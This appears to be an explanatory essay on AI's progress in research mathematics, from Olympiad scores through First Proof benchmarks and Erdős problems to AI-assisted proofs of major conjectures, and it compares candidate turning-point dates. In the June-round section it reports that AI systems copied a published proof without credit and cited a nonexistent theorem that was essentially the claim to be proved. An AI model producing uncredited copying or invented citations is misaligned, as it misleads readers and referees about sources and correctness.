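The answers were also hard to check. Aletheia produced two answers to question 7, and *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) treats one as valid and the other as invalid. The invalid answer contained two proofs, but the first had a well-hidden fatal error and the second relied on the first. To test whether an AI checker could find the error, the researchers had to remove the second proof and add an assumption that specialists take for granted, because the extra proof or the missing assumption could have distracted the checker. The Harvard Mathematics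 Department's *First Proof’s Second Batch of Math Problems Test AI* recalls that the organisers found some first-round answers nearly impossible to vet.

Aletheia is the best evidence from this round that contest skill carried over. It added a program for checking and revising to a later version of the engine that had earned 35 points, much as Huang and Yang had done for the Olympiad, and it answered questions from working mathematicians' own research. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that came from the abilities the engine had in July 2025 and how much from seven months of further training.

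### The June round

Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) says that some tools, at some expense and with some supervision, will accomplish some research tasks with some success rate and at some level of quality. People who argue about whether AI can do research are often making different assumptions about these details.

In the second round of First Proof, reported in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran all the tests themselves on ten new problems. Each AI system got 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts then graded the answers as journal referees would, without knowing which system had written each one. Nature called this round the first test to combine research-level problems, unseen solutions and formal grading.

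An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. On that standard:

- ProofCouncil, a scaffold from a team including Johannes Schmitt, passed six problems at a cost of $3,186.
- OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given one prompt per problem, passed five for $117.
- A scaffold from the University of California, Los Angeles, built on the same OpenAI model, also passed five and cost $4,799.
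- Princeton's Momus, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed one for about $1,014, after technical faults that may have spoiled parts of its run.

ProofCouncil lost another problem to errors in its connection to OpenAI, which is why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave the best score as "six or seven". Together, the systems passed seven problems. The selection of problems probably lowered the scores compared with a random sample, because the organisers had tried somewhat weaker models on these problems beforehand and none had solved any.

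Each contributor had written down how hard the problem was before seeing any AI answers. These notes allow a rough test of Litt's point about time:

| Problem | Time the mathematicians needed | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (topology) | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1 (computability) | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4 (metric geometry) | About two weeks, part-time | 0 of 4 |
| 5 (equations with random noise) | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
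| 6 (lattices) | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |

How long a problem takes people is a poor guide to whether AI can solve it. The problem people solved fastest was also the easiest for AI, but two systems solved one that had taken two mathematicians months, and no system made substantial progress on another that had taken less than two weeks.

This doesn't refute Litt's argument. The months spent on problem 6 included working out what to prove. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had been working on a larger conjecture. They settled a special case in 2020 and realised three years later that they could prove something stronger. The AI systems received the finished statement. Every problem also had a proof of at most eight pages, so the test offers little evidence about projects that need longer proofs.

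The results fit Buzzard's comparison with a new student less well, because lack of advanced knowledge wasn't the systems' main weakness. They did best when a problem resembled something already in the literature. Richard Schwartz had worked on and off for about four years to solve an old conjecture about the shortest paper Möbius band, and set problem 2 as a variation on it. Three systems solved the variation by adapting his published proof. One followed his paper almost line by line, down to the labels on the diagrams, without mentioning it. Abouzaid and colleagues note that the same answer from a human author would have led to a charge of plagiarism.

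The systems could also go beyond the literature. ProofCouncil's proof for problem 5 differed from the human one and included a somewhat stronger intermediate result. It impressed all three referees.

The models lacked good judgement about the difficult part of an argument. Referees repeatedly saw answers that proved routine steps in minute detail but skipped over the crucial one, sometimes citing a reference that didn't support it. On problem 4, ChatGPT easily deduced the result from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem, and the one ChatGPT quoted was essentially the statement it had been asked to prove.

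This kind of failure is less likely in an Olympiad proof, which can rely only on standard results that every marker knows. In research, a false citation may look like a true one until an expert reads the cited paper. Abouzaid told The FAS Current that a main finding of the round was how hard the answers are to check.

### October, and problems that nobody has solved

The third round took place in October 2026 on ten more problems, with proofs of up to 12 pages. This time wrong answers lost marks, so a system that could not solve a problem did better to submit nothing. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil solved nine and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven. Every problem was solved by at least one system. Astra's answers cost $36 in total, less than a third of what ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had cost in June.

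First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the five entrants, including Anthropic's Siege and a system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. The Kimi system solved none of the problems, despite costing about $2,000 to run. Referees judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI's best model of December 2025.

Astra still credited earlier work poorly, with adequate citations in only four of its ten answers. ProofCouncil, which used Astra as one of its models, had adequate citations in seven. Scaffolds thus helped with research problems as they had with Olympiad ones, by making a model check and revise its work. The gain was smaller than at the 2025 Olympiad, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13 points without a scaffold and solved five problems with one.

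Every First Proof problem, however, has a known and fairly short answer. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) instead tested AI systems on 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty from a collection associated with Paul Erdős. Each system had a budget of $300 per problem and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

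The same model solved seven out of ten First Proof problems for less than $4 each, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the difference. The Lean requirement and Bloom's preference for difficult problems may each explain some of it. But much of it is probably because somebody had already found a proof of a few pages for each First Proof problem, as with Olympiad problems.

Two solutions to open problems at a modest price would have astonished most people in July 2025, but by the time these appeared, AI had solved more famous problems. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that the companies announcing those results seldom disclose how many problems they tried, how much they spent or how much their mathematicians helped.

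### College and graduate school

In Quanta Magazine, Kakaes likens the Olympiad to AI starting a demanding mathematics course at college, and says First Proof arguably marked its completion of graduate school.

The first half is a reasonable description of the exam. Many gold medallists go straight on to study mathematics, and Buzzard was at that stage when he found he had nothing to offer the researchers. But machines don't acquire mathematical abilities in the order that people do. A student at that stage couldn't have translated Schwartz's proof or improved the best known results on 23 problems, as AI had done for Tao's group before the Olympiad.

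The second half overstates what the systems of February 2026 could do. Graduate students usually spend years on a thesis and learn as part of their training which questions are worth asking. First Proof required only proofs of ten lemmas, so it tested neither long-term work nor the choice of questions. The best entrant supplied about six proofs, which no one graded independently.

The June round is a more direct check, because several contributors estimated what a graduate student could do with their problems. Schwartz thought that a good student who knew the earlier Möbius band proof could solve problem 2 fairly quickly, and three systems did solve it. Srivatsav Kunnawalkam Elayavalli thought that problem 10, on von Neumann algebras, would be a good benchmark for a strong third- or fourth-year student, who might need two or three weeks. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang expected an advanced student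 in their field to be able to solve problem 8. No system passed problem 8 or 10, although some had workable strategies that an expert could perhaps have repaired. Four months after the supposed graduation, the best systems could do some things that would impress a thesis examiner, but they still failed problems that a good graduate student was expected to solve.

By October, ProofCouncil had scored nine out of ten, which made the comparison easier to defend for proving well-posed statements. Nobody has yet built a comparable test for the other parts of a doctorate. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote in June that they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

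## Earlier and later dates for the turning point

AI systems had done well at the Olympiad a year before July 2025, and since then they have settled questions that make five contest problems look minor. People who argue for other dates usually have a different kind of change in mind, so it helps to put the same four tests to every date:

- **Attention:** did mathematicians who had been ignoring AI begin to notice it?
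- **Usefulness:** could working mathematicians now get help with everyday research from a tool they could actually use?
- **Independence:** did AI produce proofs whose main ideas no person had suggested?
- **Importance:** did AI settle a question of historic importance?

Every model has learned from human mathematics, so no AI proof is entirely free of human ideas. Independence here means only that nobody told the system how to approach the problem.

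### Before the 2025 Olympiad

DeepMind's silver-medal-level score in July 2024 is the strongest alternative in terms of AI's independence, since AlphaProof found its own proofs once experts had translated the questions into Lean. But mathematicians couldn't use the system themselves, and the score doesn't seem to have attracted much attention among them. Nine months later, Andrew Granville still thought most mathematicians were ignoring developments in AI.

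The case for February 2025 is that Daniel Litt, one of Quanta's sources, judged an AI model useful for research that month. The model was OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which is the reasoning model o3-mini set to think for longer. It averaged only 0.9 points out of 42 when Petrov and colleagues tested it on proofs from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, so a model could evidently help a research mathematician while being almost unable to write a proof.

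On 9 March 2025, Litt started a social media thread mocking predictions that AI would soon do everything better than people. The thread led to a bet with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. Litt would pay $750 if, by 2030, AI could write number theory papers on its own that he judged as good as those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top mathematics journals. Otherwise, Besiroglu would pay him $250. Litt thought it quite likely that AI would be involved in such a paper by then, but quite unlikely that it could produce one alone.

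One mathematician's opinion isn't enough to date a change across the whole profession. Ernest Ryu found AI useful for an open problem in October 2025, Johannes Schmitt noticed a gradual improvement over that year, and Aaron Pixton was still getting little help with proofs in 2026. AI's usefulness depends on the subject and on how many wrong answers a person will tolerate, so there is probably no single date when it became useful to mathematicians.

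### The winter of 2025–26

Quanta itself has suggested later dates. Its August 2026 article on the Erdős problems describes a first change at the start of winter and a much bigger one in May 2026. The article does not mention the Olympiad.

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand open questions in his papers and letters, some with cash prizes. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023. In December 2025 two men in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, started giving batches of these problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They found that the model made no progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems sound easier.

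On Christmas morning, Barreto announced a proof of Problem 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in 1977. By 4 January, the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others. This time nobody could find an earlier proof, and Harmonic's Aristotle confirmed the logic.

According to Quanta Magazine, Price got a solution from one chat, had a new chat check it, and repeated this until the result looked sound. He says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the output himself. That makes these results unusually good evidence that the AI worked independently, since a person who can't follow a proof is unlikely to have supplied its main idea.

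A better example came in the spring with Problem 1196, which concerns primitive sets. These are collections of whole numbers, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}, in which no number divides another. Erdős and later mathematicians had approached the problem through probability theory for about 60 years. Physics World reported that ChatGPT, prompted by Price, took a different approach and produced a proof of less than a page. Nature reported that the strategy surprised specialists, which earlier AI solutions had not.

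These models were also available to anyone who paid for them. Bloom was surprised that most of the new solutions came from hobbyists and undergraduates, since the AI companies had stronger models of their own. But success was still rare. In January, researchers led by Google DeepMind reported that Gemini had helped them solve four of 700 conjectures that Bloom listed as open and find forgotten solutions to nine more.

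The winter's results therefore meet the independence test and part of the usefulness test, but not the importance test, because few people had tried hard to solve most of the problems. The Algorithmic Bridge ranked AI at the end of 2025 above students and below professors, which seems about right.

### The unit distance conjecture

If we put *n* points on a sheet of paper, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs. A large square grid with the same spacing gives almost 2*n*, because nearly every point has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points.

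A finer grid gives more pairs of points one unit apart. If the spacing is 1/5, a point has neighbours one unit away in 12 directions. Four of them are five steps away along a row or column. The other eight are three steps away along one axis and four along the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². That gives almost 6*n* pairs. Even finer grids can use more coincidences of this kind, but the number of pairs per point grows very slowly.

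In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better than these grids, and most mathematicians came to believe it. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a substantially better arrangement. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the whole numbers. Nobody had successfully applied these tools to the problem.

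No one could have found the counterexample by drawing pictures, because it requires too many points. According to AIhub (2026), even an improved version by the mathematician Will Sawin reportedly starts to beat the grids only at around 10^2,000,000 points, a one followed by two million zeros.

The result easily passes the test of importance. Timothy Gowers, whom OpenAI had asked to comment, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals* "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted it. Quanta called it the first historically significant proof by an AI model. Within days, other mathematicians used related techniques on more problems. Four of them, including Bloom, disproved Erdős's sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The conjecture says that a set of numbers must produce either many different sums or many different products. The version for whole numbers remains open.

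It also does well on independence. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* described the solution as the result of "a straightforward query to a chatbot". Human mathematicians then checked and simplified the proof, but they didn't suggest the approach.

AI also changed what some mathematicians do. Noga Alon of Princeton University has solved a few dozen Erdős problems but has now stopped trying, because he sees no point once AI can do it. Jacob Tsimerman announced in July, on the day he received the Fields Medal, that he was leaving academia to work at OpenAI. He had earlier called the construction "intimidating" in his comments for the company.

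The case for May 2026 is weaker on usefulness, at least at first, because OpenAI hadn't released the model. As in July 2025, a mathematician who read the news that day couldn't try it. But the public models were much better by then than they had been the previous summer, so someone who tried one out of curiosity was less likely to give up.

### The summer and autumn of 2026

Larger results followed quickly. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had used Claude Fable 5 to settle the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which move points by a rule that uses only addition and multiplication. One such map sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*), and is easy to undo by subtracting *y*² from the first coordinate.

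One can undo a map near any point where its Jacobian determinant, a quantity from calculus, isn't zero. The conjecture was that a polynomial map, whose coordinates may be complex numbers, can be undone everywhere by another polynomial map if its determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. The counterexample is a polynomial map that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place. Anyone with an explicit formula for such a map can confirm this by calculating the determinant and substituting the two points.

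On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results from Astra, then an unreleased model. Three of the results solved Erdős problems. The announcement and other developments persuaded Litt to concede his bet less than 18 months after making it.

Alpöge announced another result on 23 August, about the six-dimensional sphere. In 1947 Heinz Hopf asked which spheres have a "complex structure". For the six-dimensional sphere, this means dividing it into patches and labelling each point in a patch with three complex numbers, so that the labels fit together smoothly where patches overlap. By 1951 mathematicians had ruled this out for every larger sphere of even dimension, and an influential 1996 paper asserted that it was impossible for the six-dimensional sphere too. Claude found such a structure. Mohammed Abouzaid called the paper "so poorly written that it will take a while to check", but an OpenAI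 researcher has since formally proved a version of the statement.

According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves, and mathematicians didn't know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. OpenAI showed that such a flow can develop a singularity, where some quantity becomes infinite and the equations break down. The problem was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars.

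Kakaes reported that OpenAI's mathematicians had directed 10,000 autonomous AI agents to find the singularity. It is less clear how independent they were. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had described progress that he and Alpöge had made using a research programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. People have since argued about who deserves the credit.

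#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how prime numbers are distributed. Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which for suitable values of *s* is the infinite sum

1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and which he extended to almost all complex numbers *s*. As Andreas Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the hypothesis says that all the non-trivial zeros of this function lie on the line where the real part of *s* is 1/2. The further from this line a zero lies, the further the number of primes can stray from the standard estimate.

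Mathematicians already knew that every such zero is less than 1/2 away from the line, but no one had proved a smaller limit. OpenAI did so on 6 October, in one of 377 results it released together. Scott Aaronson gives the new limit as 3/8 in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). For a very large number *N*, a limit of 3/8 guarantees that roughly the first eighth of the digits are correct in the estimate for the number of primes up to *N*, while the full hypothesis guarantees roughly the first half.

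Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from this "quasi-Riemann" version. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) also reports that the proof combined well-known ideas in an unexpected way and needed no new concepts. Those ideas included techniques that Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had pioneered.

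Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. He had worked on it with Claude, and it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. A program that long could hide many kinds of trick, so the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled them out:

1. The statement is the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had examined it carefully.
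2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several independently written checkers accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one, provided set theory is sound.

Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Outsiders could not check the companies' prose proofs nearly as thoroughly in July 2025.

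The proof is correct, but so far nobody understands it. Kakaes reported that when Alpöge tried to get a readable version from Claude, the text ran to more than 250,000 pages. Radziwiłł complained that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that this proof "doesn't answer it at all." In *After the heroes* (2026), Neal McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard making the same point: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

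It is also unclear how much of the idea was Claude's. Alpöge is a serious number theorist, and he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which implies that he contributed before then. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo with a proposed human proof. It still needs checking, and an earlier attempt by Masullo failed.

#### The case for November 2026

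Some people regard the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the turning point instead. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates expects people to look back on it as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. Yates compares the proof to Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in a 2016 match against one of the world's best Go players. Experts hadn't expected the move, and it helped AlphaGo win.

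Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a more specific reason to single out this result in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He points out that AI's earlier successes might have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. Nobody could say that about the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as a warning sign. This is a good argument for the result's importance, because companies choose which successes to announce but did not choose this target after the fact.

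The argument for the Riemann proof is less convincing on timing. If a turning point is where things begin to change, the proof came too late. By November, Alon had given up on Erdős problems, Litt had conceded his bet, and Quanta had started a weekly newsletter to keep up with AI's results.

### What the April feature thought AI couldn't do

Kakaes's April 2026 feature described several limits of AI. Its judgement that no single result was world-beating held until the unit distance announcement in May. The feature's longer-term predictions came from the mathematicians Kakaes quoted.

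Terence Tao compared mathematics to a mountain range where human climbers are slow but can plan a route to a summit like Everest. He compared AI systems to jumping robots that can sometimes get up a 6-foot wall no human could climb. Tao said the robots might come to jump 10 or 100 feet, but that they were "nowhere near the Mount Everests of math."

The Riemann hypothesis is surely one of those Everests, and AI proved it seven months later, so anyone who read Tao's image as a forecast would have been badly misled. Tao could still have been right about the models of April 2026. He may even have been right about how they move, since nobody understands the Riemann proof well enough to say whether Claude planned a route or made a very large number of jumps.

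Tao's later remarks have a different emphasis. In an interview from about October 2026, which McBurnett quotes, he says that mathematics is leaving its "heroic age" for an industrial era in which it "will become much more large-scale". In a lecture that summer, he argued that mathematicians should put less value on being the first to prove something and more on explaining proofs. He didn't retract his earlier remark about robots in either case, but he plainly expected machines to do much more of the proving.

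Igor Pak expected problems such as whether π + *e* is rational (a ratio of whole numbers) to stay unsolved for centuries, and doubted that AI could make "any dents there at all". No one appears to have settled this question by December 2026.

It is remarkable how little anyone knows about π + *e*. We can at least show that π + *e* and π*e* can't both be rational. The numbers π and *e* are the two solutions of

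*x*² − (π + *e*)*x* + π*e* = 0

If both π + *e* and π*e* were rational, π would solve a polynomial equation with rational coefficients, which mathematicians have known since 1882 to be impossible. At least one of the two is therefore irrational, but nobody has found a way to decide which. Pak's reasons for pessimism may hold for this problem, where mathematicians have developed few techniques to combine. The quasi-Riemann proof, by contrast, drew on many known ideas. But Pak's prediction covers centuries, so eight months is too short to test it.

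Litt predicted that within 20 years AI would "surely" produce mathematics better than any human's in many measurable ways. He meant that he would be shocked if it hadn't happened by then, so early success doesn't contradict him. His other statements show more clearly how far his expectations moved. In July 2025, right after the Olympiad, he asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison 2025). The proof came 16 months later.

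He told Be Giant in August 2026 that he had wrongly expected slower progress and AI mathematicians that were more like human ones. He had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the best AI work covers only "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. He thinks the models still lack many human skills but make up for them with superhuman abilities in other areas. In September he told Lisha Li of the investment firm a16z that they still struggle to build theories and identify the right questions. When he conceded the bet, he said that AI still hadn't met its terms but that he expected it to do so very soon.

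Kakaes has also revised his view. In September 2026 he wrote that his intuition about exponential growth had been off and that the scale of the change had become clearer "over this past summer", a year after the summer his feature had called the tipping point.

The feature also includes a prediction by Ryu that proved nearly right. He expected "really, really impressive, substantial discoveries" with AI's help within a year, after two or three more model releases. Ryu worked at OpenAI by the time Kakaes published the feature, so he had an interest in making this prediction and perhaps better information than the others.

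Few people foresaw how soon the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. In August 2026, when Claude made progress on a related question, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. According to Yudkowsky, a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. At a dinner the evening before it appeared, someone asked whether a proof would take AI several more years, and Aaronson replied that one could no longer be sure of such things.

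Many famous problems remain unsolved. Of the seven Millennium Prize problems, Grigori Perelman solved one without AI, and AI has now solved two. The Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture are still open. So are P versus NP (whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve) and the "mass gap" part of a problem about the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. Bloom's website still listed 652 Erdős problems as open in August.

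### The case for no single date

Perhaps there was no turning point. AI's best Olympiad score and Epoch AI's broader index of capabilities have both risen steadily since 2024, and the exponential growth that Kakaes now describes also lacks a distinct turning point.

The obvious objection is that the results don't look smooth. AI went from minor Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis in less than a year. But steady progress in a model can produce sudden success on long proofs, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose that a proof fails if any step is wrong, and that errors are independent:

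| Chance of error at each step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Chance of completing 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 82% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 82% |

A model that improves from the first row to the second gets a little over twice as good at short proofs and goes from hopeless to occasionally successful at long ones. The numbers are only an illustration, since real systems can check and repair their work, but they show why a famous result need not mean that underlying progress had just sped up.

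Bloom's website gives a rough measure of how quickly one kind of problem is being solved. In the 20 months to August 2025, 111 problems changed from open to solved, or between five and six a month. Tao counted about 380 solved problems by September 2025, according to The Decoder, and Quanta counted 565 in August 2026. The increase of about 185 in 11 months works out to 17 a month, roughly three times the earlier rate.

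These figures suggest that progress sped up after the summer of 2025, but they overstate the increase and don't show how much of it was due to AI. The list grew from nearly 1,000 problems to 1,217, and some of the new entries may already have had solutions. Bloom also added a comments section in August 2025, which brought in many more people. Some of the solutions are human work, and others are rediscovered proofs.

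The steady view is probably right about the models' underlying ability, or close to it. It is less helpful for the history of mathematics, because people respond to events, and Alon didn't stop working on Erdős problems because a line on a graph had gone up. Gradual improvement can pass the four tests at different times, as this comparison shows:

| Date | Attention | Usefulness | Independence | Importance |
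|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024: silver-level Olympiad score | Little among mathematicians | None, since outsiders couldn't use the system | Yes, on contest problems | No |
| February 2025: o3-mini-high | Little | Yes for Litt, but not for everyone | No, since it could barely write proofs | No |
| July 2025: gold-level Olympiad scores | Some, though few people name it as their reason for trying AI | Little, since the best models weren't public | Yes, on contest problems | No |
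| December 2025 to January 2026: GPT-5.2 Pro | Mainly among people working on Erdős problems | Yes, with many failures | Yes, on minor open problems | No |
| May 2026: unit distance counterexample | Wide | Indirect, since the model wasn't public but others could use its ideas | Yes, on a major open problem | Yes |
| July to November 2026: from the Jacobian conjecture to the Riemann hypothesis | Very wide | Yes, though nobody understands the longest proof | Partly, since experts worked with the AI on some of the largest results | Yes, more than at any earlier date |
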